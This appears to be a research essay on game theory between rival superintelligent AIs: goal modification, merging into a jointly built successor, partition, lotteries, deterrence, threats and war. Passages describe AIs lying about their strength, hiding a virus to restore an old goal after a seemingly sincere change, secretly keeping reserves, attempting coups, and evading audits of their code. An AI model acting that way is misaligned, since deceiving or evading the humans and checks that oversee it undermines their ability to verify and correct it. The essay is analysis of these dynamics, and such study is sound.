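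An AI normally has good reason to keep its goal. A paperclip AI that considers switching to thumbtacks will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and will nearly always decide against it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI would change its goal only if it cares how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly observe its goal, and it expects the change to serve its old goal better than keeping that goal would.

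The AI can't keep its old goal and act as though it had the new one if other agents respond to the goal itself. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, an AI that wants only paperclips gains nothing by giving her the reward, and if Alice can foresee this, she won't treat it well. An AI that has made itself hate breaking promises will give her the reward, and Alice can foresee that too.

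Miller and colleagues discuss several things that an AI with powerful rivals might add to its goal:

- a dislike of breaking promises, so that others trust its offers
- a desire for revenge, even when revenge is costly, so that others believe its threats
- a dislike of giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone
- indifference to very improbable disasters, so that nobody can extort resources from it with a tiny chance of an enormous harm
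- a violent aversion to accepting less than, say, 80 percent of whatever is in dispute

They also describe how a paperclip AI that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which still count as paperclips under its original goal.

A dislike of breaking promises would help a merger. But a desire for revenge is close to spite, and an AI that insists on a minimum share is the unforgiving agent described earlier. Two AIs that could have merged easily might therefore make themselves unable to merge by adopting either trait.

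Suppose that in the base case each AI decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to change itself so that it can't accept less than 0.59. If only one does, the other accepts 0.41, which is slightly better than war. If neither does, they split the resources evenly, and if both do, they fight and expect 0.4 each. Judged by its original goals, each AI should change only if the other doesn't. In the only symmetrical equilibrium, each changes with a probability of 0.9, so they fight 81 percent of the time. If the demand is 0.55 instead, each changes with a probability of 0.5 and they fight 25 percent of the time.

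If one AI can change first and prove it, the other does best to give in, so the quicker AI has the advantage. B could protect itself by adopting a hatred of extortion, but Miller and colleagues point out that extortion is hard to define. Insisting on $80 out of $100 is close to blackmail, but asking for $50 isn't, and neither is a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. They also say they are very uncertain about which changes would give an AI the best bargaining position.

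A party can lie about itself more easily than it can change itself. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that each party has some incentive to exaggerate what it would get without a deal. If A convinces B that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 instead of 0.5, Nash's rule raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.58.

An AI could make itself incapable of lying, but it might not want to. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the fields if it is unsure. An AI that can't lie will say so when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses the castle half the time. An AI that can lie leaves the attacker unsure and suffers only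 the raids. Two AIs about to set their weights by military strength are in much the same position as the defender.

If many rivals were barely surviving, these pressures could replace the original goals almost entirely. Miller and colleagues suggest that each AI would keep giving up a little more of its own goal to become a more attractive ally, until all the survivors wanted nearly the same thing. Merging would be easy if they all came to want something like paperclips. But if each wanted its own survival, they would still be rivals, like two AIs that each want to rule.

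### Checking the successor

Dai is probably right that a new successor is easier to check than an existing AI. An existing AI can send its rival one program and run another. It can also sincerely change its goal and still be untrustworthy. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that adopts a new goal but first hides a virus near its own code, which will later restore the old one. After the change, the AI doesn't want to revert and may spend a lot of effort searching for the virus, and its allies have to worry about it too. A system that both sides build from scratch has fewer places to hide such a virus.

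*How could AIs see each other's source code*, a LessWrong discussion, covers the practical difficulties. One commenter suggests that an AI could keep detailed logs for its rival to audit. The logs might prove that the AI runs a certain program, but not that it runs nothing else. If the rival knew how much computing power the AI had, it could keep the AI too busy for secret work by demanding answers to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Another commenter replies that the AI might have found a faster way to solve the problems and kept it secret.

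Building a successor at a neutral site avoids much of this. When two AIs inspect each other, each controls the place its rival is inspecting, and each risks revealing its secrets. At a neutral site, neither has more control than the other. A skeptic in the same discussion answers that trusting the successor raises the original problem again, since either parent could secretly build a second agent or fail to shut itself down. That danger is real, but it concerns what the parents hold back and doesn't affect Dai's narrower claim that the successor is easier to check than they are.

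A more serious objection is that there may be no utility function to check. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, another online essay, doubts that AIs will have explicit utility functions, and compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. The objection also applies to the successor. If the parents train it as developers train today's models, they can watch every step and still not know what goal it ended up with. The essay mentions copying an AI and running the copy in various scenarios, but as with training for caution, no test can give the copy real control of everything.

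One reply is that superintelligences may understand their own workings well enough to isolate the parts that represent their values, or to rebuild themselves with goals that others can read. If so, simple goals such as making paperclips or thumbtacks would be much easier for two AIs to write down and check than anything resembling human values.

The parties can agree to merge without being certain that the successor will serve them both. If A thinks there is a probability e that it will secretly serve only B, an even split in the base case is worth 0.5(1 − e) to A, which is better than war as long as e is below 0.2. Two bold AIs with a = 2 that settle by a fair draw can each accept up to a 36 percent chance of betrayal. For two AIs with hostility k, the limit is 0.2(1 − k)/(1 + k), the same as the width of their bargaining range, so at k = 0.9 they can accept only about a 1 percent chance.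 Two AIs that care only about ruling, or whose top priorities clash, can't accept any chance of betrayal, because even their best settlement is no better than war for what they care about most.

### The bets inside a merger

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell show what goes wrong when people disagree about them. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the color. An even split gives each 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

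No robot with fixed weights will do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Dai's post had suggested averaging the parties' probabilities and their utilities separately. With equal weights, a robot built that way would assign equal probability to red and green and split the cake, so Alice and Bob would each expect 7 less utility than they could have had.

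Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reviews an older result about groups whose members disagree about probabilities. If such a group bases its decisions on one utility function and one set of beliefs, it can respect its members' unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's preferences. Nakamura finds that allowing vaguer beliefs doesn't avoid the problem. Unless there is some set of probabilities that all the members consider most plausible, the group still has to ignore someone, however slightly the members differ.

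Critch's successor keeps both sets of beliefs. At every step, it chooses the action that maximizes

w_A · P_A · E_A[u_A] + w_B · P_B · E_B[u_B],

where P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, and E_A[u_A] is A's expected utility according to A's own beliefs. The terms for B work the same way. The starting weights never change, but the effective ones, w_A · P_A and w_B · P_B, shift toward whichever party has predicted better. Critch proves that a plan is Pareto optimal for parties with different beliefs only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights.

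For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, and an event occurs that A had given a probability of 0.9 and B had given 0.3. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If the event had not occurred, the scaled weights would have been 0.125 and 0.875.

Before the event, A expects its weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, which is about 0.69. B, using its own probabilities, also expects about 0.69 for itself. Both therefore prefer this arrangement to weights fixed at 0.5, even though their expectations add up to more than 1. The effect compounds, so after five independent surprises of the same kind, B's weight is about 0.004. If something happens that B had given zero probability, B's weight falls to zero and stays there.

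These bets matter less if the parties disagree little. The result assumes that each knows what the other believes and has chosen to keep its own beliefs. Two superintelligences that shared all their evidence might seldom disagree in this way. If B knows something that A doesn't, Critch suggests that A might trade some of its weight for the information. The rule also doesn't ensure that both parties do better than without a deal, so they still have to negotiate suitable starting weights.

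The rule also gives the parties no reason to be honest about their beliefs. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, so that each AI's share equals its weight, and B truthfully reports its probability of 0.3 for some event. A believes the probability is 0.9 but does best to report about 0.77. A then gets 0.72 of the resources instead of 0.75 if the event happens, and 0.25 instead of 0.125 if it doesn't.

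### Whether the loser would still agree

The merged agent's goal doesn't change when the weights move to 0.75 and 0.25, because its makers designed it from the start to favor the better predictor. It is stable by its own standards and has no reason to reverse the shift. Whether B would sign the same agreement again depends instead on how B values what is left.

The table shows what happens after that single event. The last column gives the share B would have needed to prefer peace to a war on the base-case terms.

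| Utility of both AIs | B's share before | B's share after | Share B needs to prefer peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of share | 0.50 | 0.25 | any share above 0 |
| Square root of share | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 0.50 (by agreement) | 0 | 0.40 |

Only the first B would still choose the deal over war. The other two may well think their bet was sensible given what they believed, but they would reopen the agreement if they could. Critch and Russell recognize this, and think making such bets explicit could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties remain willing to honor them once the bets are settled.

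Economists call agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs "spurious unanimity." *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all favor requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the votes. Part of the agreement between A and B is spurious in this way, but the gain from avoiding war doesn't depend on either of them being wrong. They could keep that gain and refuse the bets by fixing the division in advance, although each would give up a bet it expects to win.

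A partition doesn't necessarily prevent the same drift, because if the two AIs stay separate but can trade, they may make these bets with each other directly. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) similarly finds that when investors differ only in their forecasts of average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast comes to dominate the market. With a partition, though, each AI can stop betting at any time.

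Stability by the successor's own standards can also be bad for one of its makers. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have both adopted an equal mixture of their goals. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave the pair with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. Under the mixed goal, surrender is worth 30 and war is worth 20, so both AIs surrender, and the former paperclip AI, having agreed to every step, now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

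It could have prevented this with a clause forbidding any later change of goal that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. In this example, the clause would leave the thumbtack side with 20 fewer thumbtacks if the war happened, though it might also prevent the threat, since there is little point in threatening an agent that can't give in. But some clauses that protect an old goal do harm. If the paperclip AI made it easy for itself to drop thumbtacks at the next change, the thumbtack AI would have no reason to trust the merger.

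### Strain from each kind of goal

If two linear AIs merge with equal weights, any disagreement about an event's probability makes the successor give all the resources to one of them, depending on whether the event happens. Suppose A gives the event a probability of 0.51 and B gives it 0.50. The successor gives everything to A if the event happens and to B if it doesn't. By their own beliefs, A expects 0.51 of the resources and B expects 0.50, so they have bet everything to improve their combined expectations by only 0.01. The pair with one bold AI and one cautious one has a similar problem. The first observation that the two had predicted differently will break the tie that their merger depends on, so they have to hold their draw before the successor learns anything.

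Hostility makes a shift in the weights more dangerous. At equal weights, the successor has reason to destroy B's resources only if k is above 1. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it has reason to do so if k is above one third, because the coefficient on B's resources is 0.25 − 0.75k. Two moderately hostile AIs could therefore build a successor that at first leaves both their projects alone, but starts to dismantle one of them after a single surprise shifts the weights.

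An absolute priority may have little effect for a long time. Suppose the successor puts A's archive first, makes it perfectly safe with 5% of the resources, and spends the rest on B's thumbtacks. If the successor later discovers a danger to the archive that it can reduce but never eliminate, it moves all the resources to protecting the archive. B can't win resources back by predicting well, because no finite increase in B's weight can put thumbtacks ahead of the archive. When two top priorities are direct opposites, equal weights make them cancel out, but only until one party predicts something better than the other.

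With an unbounded goal, the same event can raise both the goal's weight and its possible payoffs. Suppose B gave new physics a probability of one in a million and A gave it one in a billion. If the successor discovers the new physics, B's weight rises a thousandfold relative to A's, and B's possible payoffs become enormous at the same time. A keeps its reserved share if the agreement defines it as a share of the resources, but loses it if the share only results from a weight.

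An agent's wish to rule may outlast the merger. If A still exists after the handover and doesn't regard the successor as itself, it will attempt a coup whenever it has any chance of success. If A does identify with the successor, this may be because the successor shares its goal, and A might identify with it less if A's weight fell from 0.5 to 0.25.

### What an irrevocable handover settles

If A and B turn themselves into the merged agent, or shut down after giving it everything, nobody with the old goals remains to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where the makers keep some control over the system. In the base case, if the two linear AIs again give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and each can restart the war on the original terms, the loser of a bet will do so when its share falls below 0.4. The bet can therefore only move A's share between 0.4 and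 0.6, so A expects a share of 0.58 and B expects 0.54. If neither can go back, they can bet everything, and A expects 0.9 while B expects 0.7. Both would choose the irrevocable version beforehand, although one of them will end up with nothing.

The AIs have to hand over their resources before the event happens. If it happens after they sign but while B still has its forces, B will withdraw. Neither AI wants to hand over its resources first, so they could program the successor to act for A alone if B fails to deliver, and for B alone if A fails. An AI would then gain nothing by openly refusing, but it might still gain by secretly keeping a reserve.

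An irrevocable handover doesn't protect the successor from outsiders such as the third AI, and it makes mistakes permanent. The parties could run a trial first and keep their forces until it ends, but a successor with the wrong goal would have an incentive to behave well until then. Even a successor with the right goal may discover that part of that goal makes no sense. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. If that had been A's half of a merged goal, the successor would be left with only B's half, and A would no longer be there to say what it wanted instead.

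## What remains when goals cannot be merged, and when that means war

Two AIs whose goals won't combine can still divide the resources, draw lots for them, build a successor that follows fixed rules, or keep their weapons and leave each other alone. War makes sense only if none of these is better for both than fighting. It can also happen when a better option exists but something stops them from settling on it.

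### Partition

AIs that partition resources don't need to find a common scale for their goals. Partition works best when a small share of the resources can almost completely satisfy one side. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. An AI with a bounded goal could make a similar deal with an unbounded one, without negotiating weights.

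The division also has to remain acceptable to both sides when their relative strength changes. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyzes what happens when one side expects the other to grow stronger. Suppose that in the base case B expects A's chance of winning to rise soon from 0.5 to 0.5 + Δ. After that, A will accept no less than 0.8 × (0.5 + Δ), which leaves B at most 0.6 − 0.8Δ. A war now is worth 0.4 to B. If Δ is above 0.25 and B cares about the distant future as much as the present, B does better to attack at once. A would promise to keep to today's terms to avoid the war, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

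Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts between AIs and humans. More data and computing power make AIs steadily more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up their own improvement. Two rivals that can both redesign themselves each face this risk from the other. The terms of a partition can also cause a shift, as when one side gives up high ground that would help the other win the next war. Powell calculates that a concession is sure to cause fighting between patient states only if it raises the recipient's chance of victory by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 in the base case. A single piece of territory rarely raises it that much, but a large block of computing power might.

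Distance makes a partition hard to check. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across, so Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiations at its center would take 110 million years. Whoever controls a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors long before anyone else found out. Tomasik suggests keeping a balance of factions in every galaxy so that they can watch each other. Alternatively, the parties could agree on one compromise design before they expand, then spread it everywhere, so nobody would have a share of its own to enlarge. This second solution wouldn't help AIs that can't merge, because it is itself a merger.

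### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Fearon cites the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He thought few disputes are really like this, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Where payment is impossible, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

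Compensation in resources will satisfy an AI that has other uses for them, but not one that only wants to rule or one whose absolute priority is at stake. If anything will satisfy those AIs, it is a random draw.

Fearon still accepted that an indivisible prize could, in principle, leave rational states with no better option than war. Powell disagrees, because war is itself a destructive way of allocating the prize. As with the two bold AIs earlier, a lottery with the same odds as war would give each side the same chance of winning, but leave the prize undamaged. This argument holds only if the parties agree on the odds and dislike the destruction, so it fails for two AIs that care only about ruling.

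If B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still give it an expected 0.4, so it has reason to fight. A can foresee this and won't rely on the draw. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which arbitration would save both sides money, but only if the loser can't then go to court.

Weakening the loser alone isn't enough, because an AI left with nothing will take any chance of winning. If disarmament cuts B's chance to 10 percent, fighting is still worth 0.08 to it, so B will accept defeat only if it gets a consolation prize worth more than that. It is more reliable for both AIs to hand over their weapons and resources to a jointly built agent before the draw. That agent runs the draw and serves the winner, and the loser has nothing left to fight with.

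Taking turns may need less enforcement. If the turns are short compared with the future, an AI that hands over the prize on schedule can expect about half of the prize's total value, or 0.5. Refusing means war, which is worth 0.8 times the holder's chance of winning. Both AIs therefore prefer to keep taking turns as long as holding the prize doesn't raise the holder's chance above 62.5 percent. A throne or an observatory might meet this condition, but control of a rival's weapons wouldn't.

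### A successor that follows fixed rules

Clifton suggests that AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. The successor can set aside a fixed share for each party, protect an archive, or enforce the result of a lottery, without having to weigh one party's goal against the other's. This suits many of the pairs of goals for which a weighted sum gives one side everything, and it solves the loser's commitment problem because neither original AI keeps any forces.

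Merging goals in a successor AI requires both AIs to understand the successor well enough to trust it. Clifton gives three reasons they might fail. Early in a race between AIs, one that stops to design a more transparent successor could fall dangerously far behind. AIs may also become able to start a destructive war before they can design successors or inspect each other. Some systems may always be too complex to verify, because the only way to learn what they would do is to run simulations that take a lot of computation.

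A treaty also covers only what its makers foresaw, which was the weakness of the fixed rules for guarding an archive.

### Armed coexistence

If the AIs can't trust any agreement, they can still keep what they have and arm themselves well enough to deter an attack. This requires no common goal and very little communication, but it works only if both prefer what they hold to a war. Two bold AIs with a = 2 would each rather fight than keep half, and two AIs that want to rule would each rather fight than tolerate the other.

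Weapons also cost something every year, whereas a victor can stop paying for them. Powell shows that when two patient states spend fractions m_A and m_B of the total resources on arms, at least one prefers to attack if

d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d) × (p_first − p_second),

where p_first is A's chance of winning if A prepares and strikes first, and p_second is its chance if B does. Suppose that in the base case each AI holds half of the resources, spends 0.08 on weapons, and has a 53 percent chance of winning if it attacks first. Peace leaves it with 0.42 a year. War gives it 0.53 × 0.8 = 0.424 on average, so it attacks. Peace would last only if each could deter the other for less than 0.076.

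Hostility greatly lowers that limit. If both AIs have a k of 0.5, meaning that each counts half of its rival's resources as a loss to itself, each can spend only 0.028 before one of them prefers war.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace is sometimes so expensive that both sides expect to be better off fighting. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that over the last half-century, arming has reduced human welfare far more than war has.

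If deterrence fails, the two sides may still be able to limit the war. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. An AI that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if an AI thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to be restrained too. Human armies have relied on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the ban on using nuclear weapons, to judge whether an enemy would show restraint. Goldstein doubts that AIs and humans would share enough of these boundaries. Two AIs might share more of them, because they would probably want to protect similar things, such as data centers and power supplies.

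### Which settlement suits which goals

The table assumes the odds and costs of the base case, and that the AIs can carry out whatever they agree to.

| Goals of the two AIs | Partition | Lottery settlement | Successor with fixed rules | Armed coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bold (a = 2) | No, since each needs 0.57 | Yes | Yes, if it holds a draw | No |
| One bold (a = 2), one cautious (a = 0.5) | Yes, with 0.57 to 0.80 for the bold AI | Yes, with a 32 to 55 percent chance for the bold AI | Yes | Only if the bold AI already holds enough |
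| Both moderately hostile (k below 1) | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes, but no better than a partition | Yes, if it leaves out the hostile terms | Only if weapons are cheap |
| Both spiteful (k above 1) | No | No | Only to destroy the resources or leave them unused | No |
| Each wants only to rule | No | Only if a war might have no winner | Only if it enforces such a draw, or both see it as themselves | No |
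| One has an absolute priority that is cheap to satisfy | Yes | Poor, since losing the draw forfeits the priority | Yes, with resources set aside | Risky, since an attack might destroy what it guards |
| Directly opposed absolute priorities | No | Only at the exact odds of war | Only to enforce that draw | No |
| One bounded, one unbounded | Usually | Possible, but the bounded AI prefers a sure share | Yes, with a protected share | Unstable, since one side may gamble on a long shot |

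### Why agents fight when a settlement exists

Most pairs in the table have some alternative to war, so a war between them would be a costly conflict, meaning that another available outcome would have been better for everyone. Clifton attributes costly conflicts between expected utility maximizers to private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination, and believes this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. A fourth possibility is that the war isn't costly to at least one party by its own standards, in which case no settlement would be better for both.

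Private information can cause a war because an AI that doesn't know its rival's strength has to guess how much to offer. Suppose A thinks B's chance of winning is either 40 or 60 percent. A weak B would accept a share of 0.32, and a strong B would demand 0.48. Offering 0.48 avoids war and leaves A with 0.52. Offering 0.32 leaves A with 0.68 if B is weak, but leads to war if B is strong. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak, the lower offer is worth 0.54 on average, so A will make it and accept a 40 percent risk of war.

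A strong B could prove its strength. In some situations, the strongest AIs do this first, the next strongest follow to avoid being mistaken for weak ones, and eventually any AI that stays silent reveals that it is weak. But proof can expose secrets that help the rival win. Clifton suggests that the AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what is needed for a deal. They could also reveal their secrets on condition that the rival commits not to use them. Goldstein is less hopeful about AIs and humans, because they have never fought each other, what AIs can do is hard to measure, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same data.

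An AI may also be unsure how much it stands to gain. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a confrontation in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of a disaster grows. A disaster leaves both with nothing. The first to concede gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. If both sides' estimates of that extra benefit are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the model gives an 84 percent chance that someone concedes before a disaster. If both learn more about their own benefits, so that the estimates spread from 0 to 1 with the same average, the chance rises to 87 percent, because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes early and ends the confrontation. Raising the stakes, so that the benefits spread from 0 to 2, reduces the chance to 79 percent. But improving only one side's information can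 make disaster more likely if the sides were unequal to begin with.

The second cause, inability to commit, includes cases where a shift in strength breaks a partition or the loser of a lottery won't honor the result. Powell also puts disputes over indivisible prizes and wars between risk-lovers here, because in both cases the two sides would prefer some lottery to fighting if they could bind themselves to it. In miscoordination, both sides can commit, but they commit to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that AIs could agree on a backup procedure for when their first demands clash, and another for when that fails. They would still have to choose compatible procedures.

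More knowledge prevents only the wars that ignorance causes. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, and that this made war more likely because Britain realized it was unwilling to satisfy him. The sides in long civil wars usually know each other's strength after a few years, yet they keep fighting. Two AIs that can read each other's goals perfectly may likewise find that they have nothing to offer each other.

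### What a narrow range does

Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but milder hostility and even a mild taste for risk still shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept, so any mistake is more likely to lead to a proposal outside that range.

For each percentage point an AI overestimates its chance of winning, its demand rises by 0.8 points. The range therefore closes when the two AIs' estimates of A's chance of winning differ by the width of the range divided by 0.8. This difference is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the base case and 0.067/0.8, or about 0.083, if both AIs have k = 0.5.

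The other causes of war become more dangerous in the same way.

| | Ordinary AIs (k = 0) | Hostile AIs (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two estimates of A's chance that closes the range | 25 points | 8.3 points |
| Chance that the range closes if each estimate has a typical error of 5 points | 0.02 percent | 12 percent |
| Expected rise in A's chance of winning that leads a patient B to attack now | 25 points | 8.3 points |
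| How likely A must think it is that B is weak before A risks a low offer | 56 percent | 29 percent |
| Chance of war if each can bind itself in advance to demand 0.53 | 9 percent | 81 percent |

The second row assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, and that neither AI revises its estimate when it learns the other's. The fourth uses the example above, in which B's chance is either 40 or 60 percent. The last assumes that the AIs choose their demands without seeing each other's, and that both use the symmetric equilibrium strategy. War is equally destructive in both columns, and both pairs would settle peacefully if they knew everything and could trust each other completely.

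A mild taste for risk has a similar effect on sure divisions. Two AIs with a = 1.4 can divide the resources only between 0.488 and 0.512, and no sure division satisfies both if each overrates its chance of winning by about 1.8 percentage points. But if they can hold a binding lottery, their estimates can differ by up to 37 points before both prefer war. Lotteries therefore protect risk-seeking AIs even better than ordinary ones. They give hostile AIs no extra protection, so mild hostility is the harder problem.

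### Threats

Opposed goals can cause harm even when nobody wants a war. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, which isn't true of someone making an ordinary trade.

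Bargaining theory explains why such threats are tempting. Suppose that in the base case A can harm something B cares about if the talks fail, and that this would lower B's payoff by 0.4 without affecting A's. B now expects 0 from a breakdown instead of 0.4, and Nash's rule raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.7. B has a reason to prepare a similar threat against A. If it does, they return to an even split, but a breakdown is now worth 0 to both. Heavier penalties give them more reason to settle, but also make the outcome much worse if the two have bound themselves to incompatible demands.

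Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the future's value. How much is lost depends on how bad the harm is compared with the good the same resources could do. Suppose people spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats. If resources spent on harm do 100 times as much bad as the same resources could do good, the total is 0.99 − 1.00, which is slightly worse than nothing. The ratio could be this high because harm matters more morally, or because it takes fewer physical resources to produce.

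A similar problem arises on views that count good and bad separately and cap the total good. Once the good reaches that cap, more resources can't compensate for further harm. A few carried-out threats do much less damage if good and bad are counted together and harm doesn't weigh more than benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure which view is right, and they admit they haven't studied threats in depth, partly because researchers publish little about them for fear of giving people ideas.

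Conflict between agents whose goals cannot be merged is one route to suffering on an astronomical scale, which writers on the long-term future call an s-risk. The danger arises when at least one party cares about suffering, as an AI with humane goals would. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have no reason to threaten each other with suffering, because neither cares about it. The more a party cares, the more a ruthless rival can gain by threatening to create suffering, and a rival that controlled whole galaxies could create far more than has ever existed on Earth. Refusing all threats would discourage a rival that can predict the refusal, but a rival that has already committed to a threat may carry it out anyway.

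Legal systems protect people from extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with very different values would all accept such a system or that it would last. Those with the best values might also be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to others who would. Making AIs better at keeping commitments isn't clearly a solution either. Clifton warns that it could embolden them to make threats and carry them out more often.

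### Making failure less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the bargaining that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for people who delegate their decisions to representatives, and Clifton describes it as a backup for incompatible commitments. The parties only have to agree on a less harmful substitute for what would happen if bargaining failed, not on a fair division.

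Suppose A and B would both demand 0.59 and fight. They could agree beforehand to negotiate as they would have, but to replace any war with a fair draw. Nothing changes if their demands are compatible, and if they clash, each expects 0.5 instead of 0.4. Neither AI is guaranteed to be at least as well off unless both make the same demands as before, even though a clash now does them less harm. They also have to be able to prove that they will honor the draw, so this remedy requires much of the same trust as a merger.

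A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. Clifton's example is an AI that responds to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against what its makers really value. Alice could then threaten to simulate clouds when dealing with Bob's AI and expect as much in return. If the talks failed, she would simulate some clouds and no animals would suffer. She has to believe that the AI cares as much about the clouds as about what its makers value, and using the new threat must not leave her worse off than using the old one. The green paperclips in the previous section work much the same way.

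These remedies suit an opponent that uses harm only as a means. A spiteful AI wants to frustrate what its rival really values, so it wouldn't accept clouds as a substitute for suffering, and it might prefer a real war to a harmless draw. Two AIs with k above 1 would prefer war to a fair draw for everything, because the draw leaves the winner with resources that the loser would rather see destroyed.

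### How common such goals might be

Tomasik and Fearon both expected risk-loving agents to be rare, though Fearon named Hitler as a possible exception. Tomasik's reason was that agents address their most important concerns first. This is a good reason for agents with many different wants, but it is weaker for an AI with a single goal, such as making paperclips, because every paperclip may matter equally to it.

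Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason why the goals that receive the most resources may differ from those that most agents start with. Suppose someone wants private luxury, with diminishing returns, and also shrines to their own image, each as valuable as the last. If their utility is the logarithm of what they spend on luxury plus the amount they spend on shrines, they would spend all of it on luxury with 1 unit of wealth, but 999 units on shrines with 1,000. As agents grow richer, they spend a growing share on the goals whose returns diminish most slowly or not at all, including any with linear or even increasing returns. Those goals could also be positional, such as having more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

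The two views are more compatible than they look, because Tomasik counts agents, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with where the resources go. A linear goal doesn't by itself lead to war, since both AIs in the base case have linear goals and a wide range of possible settlements. Increasing returns are a greater obstacle to settlement, but a binding lottery overcomes it.

Patience may be a less obvious danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that agents who care about the distant future save more, and so may come to control more resources. Such agents also have the most to gain from attacking a rival before it grows stronger, or from fighting one war to end spending on weapons. An impatient AI might therefore tolerate an armed peace that a patient one would reject.

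Hostility closes the bargaining range only if both AIs are hostile. If 5 percent of AIs were hostile enough and rivals met at random, only one pair in 400 would consist of two such AIs. But similar training may give rivals similar goals, and contests that keep only the winner could make both of them hostile. Tests on current models are too crude to show how likely this is. If one training method produced most of the powerful AIs, hostile goals could be present in nearly all pairs or almost none.
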